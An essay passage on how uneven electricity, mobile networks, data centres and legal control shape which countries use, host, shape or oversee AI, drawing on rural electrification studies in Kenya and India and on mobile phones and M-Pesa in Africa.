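# How uneven infrastructure affects who benefits from advanced AI and who controls it

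## What a country needs in order to use, host, shape or oversee AI

People need infrastructure to use artificial intelligence (AI): electricity, telephones, data networks, data centres, and laws that bind their owners. Some countries have far more of it than others. Electricity, mobile phones and the internet spread under the same inequality, and their histories show which countries benefited and which ended up in control. If AI spreads as those technologies did, who will benefit from it, and who will decide what it does?

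The comparison rests on the idea of a general-purpose technology, which the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) defines as one that affects the entire economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Steam power and electricity are the usual examples, and the Bank counts AI among them. Such a technology yields little without what economists call complements. Electricity needs appliances, and AI needs reliable connections, users who can judge an answer, and data in the local language. Poor countries can sometimes avoid an expensive stage by leapfrogging, which means skipping an older technology and adopting its successor directly, as many did when people bought mobile phones without having had a landline. They still need the new technology's complements, such as electricity to charge the phones.

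Compute is the computing power that AI uses, supplied mostly by specialised chips in data centres. Developers need it for training, which builds a model from data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. A small number of companies, mainly in the United States and China, build these models. Alignment governance covers the rules, institutions and agreements meant to ensure that advanced AI does what people intend and stays under human control.

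### Four positions a country can hold

A country can be a user of AI, a host, a shaper or an overseer, and can hold several of these positions at once.

A country uses AI when its people, firms and public offices send requests to AI models and act on the answers. They need a power source, a device, a signal, money for data, and enough schooling to use the result. This infrastructure is cheap per person but has to reach everybody.

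A country hosts AI when the data centres are on its own soil. Unlike using AI, hosting it requires a lot of infrastructure in a few places: a large, steady power supply, fast fibre links, capital, and chips that foreign suppliers are willing and allowed to sell. A country could in principle host AI while most of its villages have no electricity.

A country shapes AI by influencing what models learn and how they behave. It can train a frontier model, which is expensive, or fine-tune an existing one, which is cheaper. Fine-tuning means training the model further for a local purpose, and it requires skilled people, local data and some compute, which might be rented abroad.

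An overseer has the power to inspect an AI system or its developer and to require changes, delay or withdrawal. The infrastructure for oversight is mostly legal and human. A government needs laws that cover the developer, staff who can test a model, and some leverage, which it has if the developer operates on its territory or wants access to its market. It also needs money. Regulators in low-income countries were far more likely than those in rich ones to tell the World Bank that inadequate budgets kept them from fulfilling their mandate.

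A country can easily use or host AI without being able to shape or oversee it. A government may host a foreign company's data centre and have no say over the models running inside it, and a country whose people use AI enthusiastically may not oversee any of it.

The World Bank sorts the options differently, into adopting existing AI tools, adapting them to local needs, and advancing the frontier, with each step requiring more investment, skills and infrastructure. Adopting corresponds to using AI, adapting to the cheaper kind of shaping, and advancing to hosting combined with the more expensive kind. None of the three covers oversight of frontier developers. The Bank does discuss governments as regulators, and suggests that poorer ones begin with voluntary industry standards, but its chief economist, Indermit Gill, writes in the foreword that developing countries should let the rich world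 "agonize over whether AI will one day doom humanity". This is a reasonable position, since officials and money are scarce and a better weather forecast is useful this season. But whoever oversees the developers also makes decisions that affect ordinary users in countries with no part in the oversight.

### One request from a rural clinic

Suppose a clinical officer in rural Kenya, a health worker who diagnoses and treats patients without being a doctor, types a child's symptoms into a phone and asks an AI assistant whether she has missed anything. A similar tool already exists. Michigan Public (2026) reported on AI Consult, which Penda Health tested in 16 Kenyan primary clinics. Officers typed their notes into a computer while GPT-4o, a model from the American company OpenAI, checked them in the background. Those clinics are in and around Nairobi. In an earlier study of the tool, *AI-based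 Clinical Decision Support* (2025), clinicians who had it made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, so a rural clinic would have good reason to want something similar.

The request passes through eight links.

| Link | Who or what could cut it off | Who could change what the clinic gets |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | The utility, through an outage or a disconnection | The utility and the Kenyan government, through tariffs and the routing of lines |
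| Handset | Theft, breakage, a flat battery | The makers of the phone and its operating system, through updates |
| Mobile network | The operator, or the Kenyan government by ordering a shutdown | The operator, through coverage and data prices |
| Undersea cable | A ship's anchor, or the cable's owners | The owners, through capacity and price |
| Foreign data centre | Its operator, or the government of the country where it stands | The operator, by rationing or repricing its service |
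| Chips | Their makers and the governments that license exports, by withholding new supplies | The chip designers, through what the next generation can run |
| Model | The developer, by blocking users or retiring the model | The developer, by retraining it or altering its standing instructions |
| Law binding the model's owner | The government of the developer's home country | That country's legislature, officials and courts |

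Kenyans control much of the near end of this chain, which is also where failures are most common. The two nearest links are phones and electricity, and electricity is much scarcer. The Center for Global Development's *Cutting Through the Noise* describes an experiment with rural grid connections in Kenya in which 85 percent of the comparison households had a cellphone and 5 percent had electricity. A basic handset there can cost as little as 8 dollars, but it carries only voice and text. The officer therefore needs either a smartphone or an assistant that works by phone call. Still, somebody in the district can usually do something about a failure at this end. For example, a clinic can buy a solar panel or a second SIM card.

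Interruptions at the far end of the connection are presumably rarer, but nobody in Kenya can fix them. The developer can also affect users without cutting them off, since a retrained model may answer the same question differently next month while the officer's phone looks exactly the same. The model's initial training matters as much. According to the World Bank, one medical AI in Nigeria kept suggesting more laboratory tests than local practice called for, because its training data came from richer countries and reflected their medical norms.

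Kenya does have some oversight of its own. Its Ministry of Health approved the 2025 study of AI Consult and, in November 2026, described talks on using AI to improve clinical decisions and disease surveillance. The ministry can decide whether the country's clinics should use a tool, but it has no comparable power to make OpenAI retrain a model or keep one running.

The last link, the law, looked theoretical until June 2026. Export controls limit what goods or technology a country lets foreigners have, and they had mostly covered objects such as chips. On June 12 the US Commerce Department applied them to AI models, in a letter requiring the American developer Anthropic to get a licence before any export of its Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic disabled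 Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026). The department then relaxed the controls, and Fable 5 was back worldwide by July 1 (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, later told a congressional committee that the order had gone through no interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026).

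The letter did not include GPT-4o. But a clinic whose assistant ran on Fable 5 would have lost that assistant for nearly three weeks, even though the clinic's power, phone and network all worked. Neither other American agencies nor a Kenyan ministry had a formal review of the decision.

The clinic could run a small model offline on its own hardware, as the World Bank recommends for places with poor connections. Its requests would then no longer depend on the network, the cable or the foreign data centre. The clinic would still depend on whoever trained the model, and would probably have to accept a less capable one.

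### Why arrival is a poor measure of gain

Suppose instead that every link works and the assistant is available in every district, so that AI could be said to have arrived in Kenya. The best-known evidence on how much a technology's arrival benefits a country comes from Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* They studied 25 technologies in 139 countries, from the mechanised spindles of 1779 to the internet, which they date to 1983. For each technology they had a yearly measure of quantity, such as telephone lines, electricity produced or the number of computers.

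If one plots such a quantity against time, the curves for different countries have much the same shape but sit in different places. A curve shifted to the right belongs to a country that started late. The size of that shift is the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its first use in the country. A curve that sits lower belongs to a country that uses less of the technology for the size of its economy, even long after the start, and this height is the intensity of use. Leaving out the terms for national income and economy-wide productivity, the equation is roughly

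$$y_{ct} = a_c + b\,t + k\,\ln(t-\tau-D_c)$$

where $y_{ct}$ is the logarithm of the quantity in country $c$ and year $t$, $\tau$ is the year of invention, $D_c$ is the adoption lag and $a_c$ sets the height. The logarithm on the right climbs steeply just after adoption and then flattens. A country whose curve is still bending sharply must therefore have started recently, which lets the economists estimate $D_c$ even where nobody recorded the first use. They took $b$ and $k$ for each technology from countries with long records, usually the United States, Britain and France, and assumed that they hold elsewhere. Intensity is then $a_c$, corrected for the late start, relative to the average of 17 "Western" countries (a list that includes Japan).

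The average lag was 42 years, but it was much shorter for newer technologies: 130 years for spindles, 47 for electricity, 14 for cellphones and 6 for the internet. Lags also shrank about 40 percent faster outside the West than within it, so they converged, while intensity of use diverged. The average country used these technologies at 47 percent of the Western level, and outside the West, relative intensity fell by about half a percent for each year later that a technology was invented. On that trend, a technology invented in 1920 has about 61 percent of the relative intensity of one invented in 1820.

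Comin and Mestieri then fed both trends into a model of economic growth to see how much of the widening income gap it could reproduce. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. By their calculation, the actual gap grew by a factor of 3.9 and the simulated gap by 2.95, or about 75 percent as much. Lags accounted for half of the model's nineteenth-century divergence. Intensity was the main cause in the twentieth century. When they held it at its pre-industrial level and let only the lags change, relative incomes in 2000 were almost the same as in 1820.

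I would not read "accounts for" as "caused". In this method, intensity is whatever is specific to a country and a technology that the other terms don't explain, and the economists leave open why it diverged. Low use could keep a country poor, but poverty could also keep use low. When they allowed demand for technology to rise faster than income, the share explained fell to 67 percent, which is reassuring about the size of the result but doesn't show which causes which. They also discarded about a third of their estimates as implausible or imprecise.

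In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), Fink, Menéndez and Raffo of the World Intellectual Property Organization applied the same method to 31 technologies. They again found divergence for those invented before 1990, but they found convergence for the three invented later, the 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks. For 4G, they put developing economies at 135 percent of the rich-country level and took this as evidence of leapfrogging. However, the data for these three technologies count everyone a network covers, whether or not they use it, which is closer to measuring a technology's arrival than its use. For cellphones and the internet, Fink and colleagues report average intensities of about 43 and 44 percent.

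AI assistants have spread quickly, but their use is already split in the same way. Middle-income countries supplied half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch, whereas electricity took about 40 years to reach poorer countries. Yet by April 2025, according to the World Bank, nearly 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 4.7 percent in lower-middle-income countries such as Kenya and 0.7 percent in the 25 or so low-income countries. The gap is wider across whole populations, because a smaller share of people in poorer countries use the internet.

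The gains from AI depend on how many people use it and what they manage to do with it, which the date of its first use in a country doesn't show. Kenya had AI support for diagnosis as soon as the first Penda clinic switched it on. But according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, to reduce errors at its clinics Penda also had to fit the tool to the way its clinical officers already worked and actively encourage them to use it.

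## Electric grids in rural Kenya and India

When India became independent in 1947, only 1,500 of its villages had electricity. By 2004 about 467,000 had some supply, yet 57 percent of rural households still had no connection to the grid, according to *Out of the Darkness and into the Light?* (Burlig and Preonas, 2024). Governments in Asia and Africa have since paid to run lines to many of the remaining homes. Economists have studied how people used the power and found that households often gain very little when infrastructure reaches them.

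### Why the last connections cost most

The distribution network is the part of a grid that carries power from a local transformer to houses, over poles and low-voltage wires. It is a standard example of a natural monopoly, an industry in which one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than two could. A rival company would have to put up a second line of poles along the same road, and the two companies would have to cover the cost of both lines from the same set of customers. Power stations can compete, since several can feed the same wires.

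Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2019), in *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification*, estimated how costs fall with scale in western Kenya, using budgets for 77 communities. If a project connects $M$ households in one community, the average cost per household in US dollars is roughly

$$\frac{2453}{M} + 999 - 3.2M$$

The 2,453 dollars is a fixed cost that the households share. The last term reflects distance, because each new house is closer to an existing line as the network fills in. Connecting a single household costs about 3,450 dollars, while connecting ten costs about 1,210 each. For 85 households, the size of a typical community in the study, the formula gives about 760 each, close to the economists' own estimate of 739. Adding one more household to those 85 costs only about 450.

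A utility that charges new customers $450, the cost of adding them, can't recover the $739 it spends on average per connection. If it charges $739, it turns away people willing to pay the $450 it costs to connect them. The textbook answer is to charge $450 and have the government cover the difference, so the state usually ends up setting prices and paying part of the bill.

The last villages to get electricity cost the most per household to connect because they tend to be small and remote. Before India's big electrification programme, villages of over 4,000 people were twice as likely as those under 500 to have power for homes, farms and businesses alike. The programme's planners budgeted 1.8 million rupees per village plus 2,200 rupees per household. Assuming five people per household, that is 6,700 rupees per household in a village of 2,000 people and 32,200 in a village of 300. The Kenyan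 figures leave out a similar cost because every community in the study already had a transformer. At the median price of 21,820 dollars, a new transformer would add about 260 dollars per household.

### The Kenyan experiment

In 2007 the Kenyan government set up a Rural Electrification Authority, which ran lines to market centres, secondary schools and health clinics first, so that nearby homes could connect later. By June 2014 the agency reported that 89 percent of these facilities had power. Most homes around them did not. Lee and his colleagues wanted to know what it would take to connect these homes and whether it would be worth the money.

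The economists worked with the agency to choose 150 communities in the counties of Busia and Siaya. Each consisted of the households within 600 metres of a transformer, and 94.5 percent of those households had no connection. The standard price of a connection was 398 dollars, and most people in the area had a yearly income below 1,000 dollars. The economists randomly assigned 75 communities to keep that price and 25 to each of three subsidy levels. Households in the subsidised communities had eight weeks to accept the offer, which included free basic wiring with one bulb socket and two outlets.

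| Price of a connection (dollars) | Discount | Share of households that took it |
|---|---|---|
| 398 | None | 1.3% |
| 284 | 29% | 7.1% |
| 171 | 57% | 23.7% |
| 0 | 100% | About 95% |

Almost everyone wanted electricity when it was free, but cutting the price by 57 percent raised take-up by less than 25 percentage points. Both the Ministry of Energy and the economists had expected a larger increase.

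The prices also give a rough measure of what a connection is worth to people. A household that would pay 171 dollars but not 284 values it somewhere in between. Across a typical community, these values add up to 12,421 dollars, or 147 per household. Connecting every household would cost about five times as much, 62,618 dollars or 739 each, so the community as a whole would lose 50,197 dollars. To justify the programme, each connection would have to bring another 593 dollars of benefits that the household had ignored when deciding, such as its children's higher earnings later or a neighbour's use of its lights.

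A partial subsidy leads to a larger loss per connection. At 171 dollars, the price the government later adopted for its own mass programme, only about a quarter of households would connect. With fewer households sharing the fixed cost, the loss would be 935 dollars per connection.

Lee and colleagues checked the valuation with a second estimate, based on how much electricity people used. Newly connected households consumed about 10.8 kilowatt-hours a month, roughly a third of what it takes to run basic lights, a television and a fan every day. At 10 kilowatt-hours a month, the connection is worth between 98 and 293 dollars over its lifetime, depending on how strongly demand responds to price. At 190 kilowatt-hours a month, the average in Nairobi, it would be worth at least 1,857 dollars. The wire could carry far more power than these families could afford to use, so their intensity of use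 was low.

The economists then surveyed the families about 16 and 32 months after connection. They detected no effect on assets, consumption, health or children's test scores. An index of the main economic outcomes rose by 0.02 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.06, so a gain much above 0.14 is unlikely. People with electricity did report being more satisfied with life, and this result remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. It might be a real benefit that the other questions missed, or people might have given the answers they thought the surveyors wanted.

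These findings don't cover the clinics, schools and markets that had been connected earlier. Lee and colleagues point out that the gains from powering those places could be large and that nobody had measured them. A power line that does little for the houses along it might still help a clinic a good deal by letting it keep a computer running.

### Credit, blackouts and missing poles

Some families may have valued electricity but been unable to raise the money in eight weeks. Before the experiment, 57.6 percent of households asked whether they would pay 171 dollars for a connection said yes. The share fell to 27.2 percent when they were asked whether they would pay within six weeks, close to the 23.7 percent who actually paid. Using the answers without a deadline raises the estimated average value of a connection to 447 dollars, still well below cost.

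Offers of a loan raised the estimate to about 744 dollars, roughly the cost of full coverage. But these answers are hard to believe. More than half of the households offered a hypothetical package worth 915 dollars said they would accept, twice the share that took a real connection at 171 dollars. A lack of credit also can't easily explain why families who got a free connection showed so little gain, unless they couldn't afford appliances either.

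The service was poor. Households waited an average of 188 days for power after filing their paperwork. Over 14 months, 29 of the 150 transformers had a long blackout, lasting four months on average. The economists found no strong statistical evidence that recent blackouts reduced demand, though a family that had seen a neighbour's lights stay off for that long might reasonably decline to pay for a connection.

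Construction costs may have been too high. The economists sent people to count electricity poles and found 21.3 percent fewer than the project budgets covered. In a small set of detailed invoices, contractors had also charged a third more for travel than the routes seemed to require. Some of this money went to contractors rather than being wasted, but it still made connections more expensive for the public.

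Fixing just one of these problems wouldn't have made mass connection worthwhile. Lee and colleagues also considered a case in which Kenya fixed all of them at once, with easier credit, no transformer failures, no delays, no missing poles and 30 years of growth in income or electricity use. In that case, they estimated a gain of 83 dollars per household by the first method and 166 by the second, instead of a loss. This suggests that rural electrification can be worthwhile, but under conditions that Kenya was far from meeting.

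The average also hides differences between neighbours. In a review, *Does Household Electrification Supercharge Economic Development?*, Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2019) separated families willing to pay at least 171 dollars for a connection from those who would connect only at a lower price. The first group acquired many more kinds of appliance after connecting, while the second acquired hardly any. The first group had also earned about twice as much before connecting. The subgroups are small, so this evidence is only suggestive, but if it is right, a subsidised grid could widen inequality within a village even as it reaches everyone.

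Some benefits take longer than thirty-two months to appear. A child who studies under electric light won't earn more for years, and a family may need a decade of rising income before it can buy a refrigerator. But a longer comparison would be harder, because households in the control group get electricity over time too. By the follow-up surveys, 12.2 percent of them had it, partly through the government's own programme.

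### Returns in Indian villages of different sizes

India's programme was much larger. In 2005 the national government launched the Rajiv Gandhi Grameen Vidyutikaran Yojana (RGGVY), which extended or strengthened the grid in more than 400,000 villages. It gave free connections to households below the poverty line and, unlike a programme limited to homes, also paid for infrastructure to serve irrigation pumps, small businesses, schools and clinics.

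The programme did not assign villages at random, but two of its rules made useful comparisons possible. In the first wave, a village qualified only if it had a neighbourhood of more than 300 people. Villages just above and just below that line should otherwise be similar, so Burlig and Preonas compared over 10,000 of them using a method called regression discontinuity. They included only villages with a single neighbourhood, where the census population determined eligibility.

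For their second comparison, Burlig and Preonas used the programme's timing. The government funded 229 districts between 2005 and 2008 and another 331 between 2008 and 2011. They compared changes in the early districts with changes in the later ones, a method called difference-in-differences. This comparison covers villages of every size, but it assumes that the two groups of districts would have followed similar paths without the programme.

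The programme brought electricity to about one in seven of the households that had lacked it in the early districts, and satellite images show eligible villages growing brighter at night. But three to five years later, it had changed spending very little. The economists could rule out an average rise of more than 2 percent in villages near the 300-person cutoff and more than 8 percent across the early districts.

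Since many homes remained unconnected, they also estimated the effect of "full electrification" by dividing the programme's effect on spending by its effect on electricity supply. In small villages, they could rule out a rise in spending of more than about 30 percent. In larger ones, with a median of 2,076 people, their central estimate was a near doubling, but it is very imprecise, with a range from a sizeable fall to more than a tripling. A difference between small and large villages is still plausible, because the number of firms grew by 10 percent in villages of over 3,000 people, while small villages saw no such growth.

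Burlig and Preonas then calculated the investment's internal rate of return over 20 years. This is the yearly interest rate at which the benefits just repay the initial cost, and development banks often look for 10 to 12 percent.

| People in village | Initial cost per household (rupees) | Internal rate of return | Chance that extra spending repays the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 32,200 | 0% | 16 to 24% |
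| 1,000 | 11,200 | 13% | 9% |
| 2,000 | 6,700 | 33% | 91% |

The initial costs assume five people per household, and the last column uses an interest rate of 10 percent.

The rates of return are based on the value of the electricity that households use, as in the second Kenyan method. With a straight demand curve, that value is half the price times the quantity, divided by the elasticity, which measures how strongly demand responds to price. A newly connected household in a small village used about 54 kilowatt-hours a month at 2.64 rupees each. With an elasticity of 0.62, its benefit is about 115 rupees a month. The 60 households in a village of 300 people gain about 83,000 rupees a year from an investment of 1.9 million. Assuming no growth in population or use, the investment takes 23 years to repay. A village of 2,000 people has 400 households, each using about 73 kilowatt-hours a month.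 They gain 750,000 rupees a year from an investment of 2.7 million, which takes less than four years to repay.

The two ways of measuring benefits agree for the smallest and largest villages but disagree for villages of 1,000. There, the return based on the value of household electricity just clears the usual threshold, but the spending estimates suggest the investment is unlikely to pay for itself. All the rates of return also depend on India's low construction costs and heavily subsidised electricity prices. The calculation includes the cost of building the lines but not the losses on power sold below cost, so the true returns are probably lower.

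### Why earlier studies found large gains

Earlier studies had found much larger effects. In South Africa, Dinkelman (2011) found that electrification raised women's employment by 9 to 9.5 percentage points in places where only 7 percent of women had jobs. Rud (2012) found higher manufacturing output in Indian states that had more electricity. Lipscomb, Mobarak and Barham (2013) studied Brazilian counties over several decades and found gains in house prices and in the Human Development Index, which combines income, health and education.

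The studies' methods may explain part of the difference. Governments often electrify places that are already growing or politically favoured, so in a simple comparison, some gains that appear to come from electricity would have other causes. Dinkelman avoided this problem by using the slope of the land, since steep ground makes lines more expensive. Lipscomb and colleagues simulated how Brazil's grid would have spread if engineers had considered only geographical costs, then used the result to isolate the part of its growth due to geography.

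These methods work if geography affects jobs and incomes only through electricity. Lee and colleagues doubt this. Steep land also makes roads more expensive, and South Africa's new government was building roads and other services in poor areas during the same years. Bensch, Gotz and Peters (2019) found that slope predicted employment even in areas without electricity, which suggests that Dinkelman's estimate reflects more than the effect of electricity.

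Scale is another possible explanation. Brazil expanded its transmission network from 2,359 kilometres in 1950 to 167,443 in 2000 and built power stations to supply it, bringing electricity to factories, schools and clinics as well as homes. A study of whole counties can include a job at a new factory 20 kilometres away, which researchers surveying newly connected homes might never link to the grid. The Kenyan experiment connected homes in villages averaging 535 people and was unlikely to attract a factory.

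Burlig and Preonas suggest that village size explains much of the disagreement between studies, and their own results support this at the extremes. But village size can't explain all of it. The South African communities had roughly 1,150 people, close to the size at which the Indian programme barely broke even. A study in the Philippines, where villages had about 1,200 people, found that higher spending repaid the cost of the grid within a year.

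Income and other complements to electricity probably matter too. South Africa's income per person at the start of its programme was about four times India's in 2005. When the United States began to electrify its farms in 1935, its income per person was roughly eight times that of Kenya or India at the start of their programmes. American farmers could also get loans for appliances, and officials showed them how to use electricity to cool milk and irrigate.

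Some of the best evidence on complements comes from the same 300-person rule in India. Fetter and Usmani (2019) found that electrification raised employment outside farming more in villages that grew guar, a bean whose price rose sharply during the programme. People there had money to spend and a crop to process, so they could use the power. By contrast, Kline and Moretti (2014) found that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large American public power and development scheme, brought similar benefits to counties with and without existing manufacturing.

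Electricity seems most likely to raise incomes where people can already afford to use it or where firms are ready to grow, and connecting a poor household doesn't create those conditions. Planners may still have good reasons to connect the household, such as fairness or its children's future, but they can't justify it on the grounds that its income will rise quickly.

### Who still has no electricity

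In 2024, 655 million people had no electricity, and 563 million of them lived in Sub-Saharan Africa. These are the newest figures from Tracking SDG7's *Access to Electricity*, a chapter of the 2026 progress report on the United Nations goal of universal access by 2030. The International Energy Agency's separate count for the same year is higher, at 730 million (*Access to electricity stagnates, leaving globally 730 million in the dark*, 2025).

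Between 2010 and 2024, the number of rural people without electricity fell from 383 million to 16 million in Central and Southern Asia. In Sub-Saharan Africa it rose from 376 million to 447 million, because population grew faster than connections. Worldwide, 89 million people gained access in 2024, but the number without it fell by only 11.5 million, according to SEforALL's *Universal Electricity Access by 2030*. *A record number of people in Africa gained electricity access in 2025*, by Cozzi, Wetzel and colleagues (2026) at the International Energy Agency, suggests that progress has since sped up.

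Kenya has done better than most of its neighbours at providing electricity. The share of its people with electricity rose by about four percentage points a year from 2010, reaching 77 percent by 2024, but 13 million still had none. These figures count a small solar system as access if it meets a minimum standard, so they are a poor measure of how much power a household can use.

Many people without electricity live close to a power line, as they did in Busia and Siaya. In Burundi, Liberia and Rwanda, surveys in communities with a grid found that only 31 to 38 percent of households had connected to it, because of the connection fee and the cost of wiring the house. Solar power avoids the cost of the line, but Tracking SDG7 reports that only 22 percent of households without electricity could afford the monthly payments on a basic solar home system.

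### Who controlled the grid

Kenyan institutions ran the country's grid, and their dispute over the price of a connection shows how control worked. The price had been 398 dollars since 2004. Kenya Power, the national utility, estimated that a rural connection actually cost 1,435 dollars, and in 2013 it proposed charging 796. The government refused. Kenya Power then announced that it would stop making rural connections except to homes a single cable away from a line, and the government agreed to cover its losses for a time. Those subsidies ended in February 2014, and newspapers again reported that the price would double, but it stayed at 398 dollars. In May 2015 the government cut it to 171 dollars.

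Ordinary Kenyans had no formal part in these decisions, but they had newspapers and a government that needed their support, and the price had been a regular public issue since 2012. It is impossible to say how much this pressure mattered, but the government twice chose a lower price than its own utility wanted. In the terms used earlier for AI, Kenya both hosted and oversaw its grid.

The funding also gave foreign lenders some influence. The price cut depended on a $364 million programme funded mostly by the African Development Bank and the World Bank. The same two banks now lead Mission 300, a plan to connect 300 million Africans by 2030. The African Development Bank has pledged $18 billion to it and the World Bank $35 billion. Thirty countries have launched national energy compacts under the plan, which cover reforming utilities as well as building lines. A government that relies on these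 lenders presumably has to listen to them about how to run its grid.

In India the central government controlled the funding. Local utilities surveyed the villages, states turned the surveys into district plans, and the Rural Electrification Corporation, under the Ministry of Power, approved the plans and released the money. Villagers' main influence was their vote. Min and Golden (2014) found evidence that Indian politicians manipulate the power supply before elections, for example by tolerating more electricity theft. This is a crude form of accountability, and it can leave the utility with less money for repairs.

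Once connected, a household could decide how much electricity to buy but had little control over the service. Customers in Busia could not make the utility replace a burnt-out transformer, and they could not switch to a competitor because the utility was a natural monopoly. American farmers had more control in the 1930s. They formed cooperatives, borrowed from the federal government at low interest, and took responsibility for connecting their own farms and repaying the loans.

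Home solar systems let a family get electricity without the utility, but the company that sold the system may still control it. Many companies sell the systems on credit and, until the family has paid in full, can disable them remotely if it misses a payment.

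## Mobile phones and mobile money in Africa

In 1999, the Kenyan phone company Safaricom expected the country to have three million mobile subscribers by 2020. Ten years later, Safaricom alone had over 14 million (Aker and Mbiti, 2010, *Mobile Phones and Economic Development in Africa*). Phones had reached many villages without landlines or electricity, and private companies built most of the networks.

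| Subscriptions per 100 people | Landlines | Mobile phones |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 2022 | 0.6 | 88 |

The first landline figure, from Aker and Mbiti, covers Africa, while the others cover sub-Saharan Africa. The second landline figure comes from The Outlier, a South African data journalism site, and the mobile figures are World Bank data from FRED's *Mobile Cellular Subscriptions*. Worldwide, landlines peaked at 19 per 100 people in 2006, according to ITU's *5G subscriptions already represent more than one-third of all mobile broadband subscriptions* (2025). In most African countries, landlines never came close to that level before mobile phones replaced them.

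### Why phones arrived before power lines

A landline network needs a wire along every road and a smaller one into every house, while a mobile base station serves everyone within 5 to 10 kilometres. The transformers in the Kenyan electricity experiment served homes within 600 metres, so a base station covers at least 70 times the area. Operators could run base stations without the grid by using diesel generators, and customers could charge their phones at a shop with a car battery. In much of the region, people with mobile phones came to outnumber those with electricity, according to The Economist's *In much of sub-Saharan Africa, mobile phones are more common than access to electricity*.

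Once a tower is up, another customer costs the operator very little. The Kenyan utility had to spend about 450 dollars on poles and wire to add one more household, while a new phone user within range of a tower only has to buy a handset. Several companies can also put up towers in the same town, so governments could license private competitors instead of relying on one utility. Buys, Dasgupta and colleagues (2009) found that a place was more likely to have a tower if its country had a more competitive phone market. Towers were also more common in richer and more crowded places, and less common on steep land or far from main roads, so the last villages to get a signal were often the kind that waited longest for electricity.

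Prepaid credit suited customers with little money and irregular incomes. They paid cash for a small amount of airtime and bought more when they could, with no monthly bill to fall behind on. Mohammed Ibrahim, the Sudanese businessman who started the African phone company Celtel, said that mobile phones could not have worked in Africa without prepaid "because it's a cash society". Phone companies sold the airtime through corner shops and street sellers.

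Handsets were expensive at first. Around 2010, the cheapest one in Kenya still cost half the average monthly income. Prices fell, and people shared phones. In 2009, 47 percent of Kenyans owned a phone, but 80 percent owned or could borrow one.

Landlines were a poor alternative to mobile phones. Kenyan firms reported waiting 100 days for a landline, and most paid a bribe, averaging $117, to get one. They then lost service on 36 days a year. By 2003, more than four-fifths of firms surveyed in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda had mobile phones.

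Subscription counts exaggerate how far phones have spread, because many people have several SIM cards. Kenya had 88 million subscriptions in June 2026, or 165 for every 100 people, according to Techweez's *Mobile Subscriptions Rise to 88 Million as Mobile Penetration Hits 165%* (2026). Ownership is a better measure. The United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU (2026), estimates that 57 percent of people aged 10 and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone, compared with over 95 percent in high-income countries. Far fewer people in low-income countries use the internet on a mobile phone.

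### Fish in Kerala and grain in Niger

Before mobile phones, a fisherman in Kerala, in southern India, had to choose where to land his catch without knowing the price there. If too many boats came to the same beach, fish rotted while buyers further along the coast paid more. Mobile coverage reached different parts of the coast at different times, so Jensen (2007) could compare markets before and after they got a signal, and against markets that didn't have one yet.

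Once fishermen could call ahead, prices in different markets moved closer together and less fish went to waste. Fishermen's profits rose by 8 percent and consumer prices fell by 4 percent, according to Aker and Mbiti's summary of the study. Fishermen and consumers could both gain because people ate fish that would previously have rotted.

Mobile phones helped grain traders in Niger, even though grain can be stored and better information should therefore matter less than it does for perishable goods. Without a phone, a trader had to make a round trip of two to four hours to check the price in a market 65 kilometres away. A phone call took two minutes and cost about half as much, counting the value of the trader's time. Aker (2010) used the gradual arrival of mobile coverage to measure the effect of phones, and found that they reduced differences in grain prices between markets by 10 percent.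 In related work, she found that traders with coverage checked more markets and sold in more of them, and that their profits rose by 29 percent a year. Consumers faced smaller price swings over the year. She didn't measure whether farmers gained.

Some people can lose when prices converge. If traders start moving grain from a region where it is cheap to one where it is expensive, buyers in the cheaper region pay more. In Aker and Mbiti's simple model of two such regions, the total gain exceeds the total loss, but who ends up better off depends on the market.

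Phone companies chose where to build first, so these comparisons are convincing only if markets that got coverage early were not already changing in other ways. Two findings make this more plausible. In Niger, the effect was larger between markets that were far apart and connected by bad roads, where information had been hardest to get. In Uganda, Muto and Yamano (2009) found that coverage made farmers about 10 percent more likely to sell bananas, which spoil quickly, but found no such effect for maize, which can be stored.

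The evidence on jobs is weaker. Klonner and Nolen (2008) found that mobile phone coverage in rural South Africa raised employment by 15 percent, mostly among women. They used terrain to predict where companies would put towers. Their study shares a weakness with Dinkelman's study of electricity there, because terrain could affect employment in other ways.

### How M-Pesa might have reduced poverty

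M-Pesa, Safaricom's mobile money service, grew out of a British government grant of one million pounds to Vodafone, a British phone company and one of Safaricom's owners. The original plan was to offer small loans, but customers were more interested in sending money, so Safaricom launched the service for that purpose in March 2007.

Suppose a worker in Nairobi wants to send money to her mother in western Kenya. She gives cash to an agent, often a shopkeeper, who adds the same amount to her M-Pesa account. She transfers it by text message, and her mother withdraws the cash from an agent near home. Safaricom charges a fee, but in 2008 sending 1,000 shillings (about 15 dollars) through M-Pesa cost two-fifths as much as using the post office and one-fifth as much as sending it by bus. Kenya had only about 600 cash machines when M-Pesa began, but the service needed no bank branch, internet connection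 or smartphone.

M-Pesa's early users were richer and more urban than other Kenyans, and many already had bank accounts, but poorer people soon followed. By the time Suri and Jack (2016) published *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*, 96 percent of households had at least one user. Suri and Jack had earlier found that people with access to M-Pesa coped better with illness or a loss of income, because more relatives and friends sent them money and it arrived faster. An independent replication, *Mobile money, risk sharing and transaction costs* (2019), supported those results, though it couldn't confirm that rural people benefited more than urban ones.

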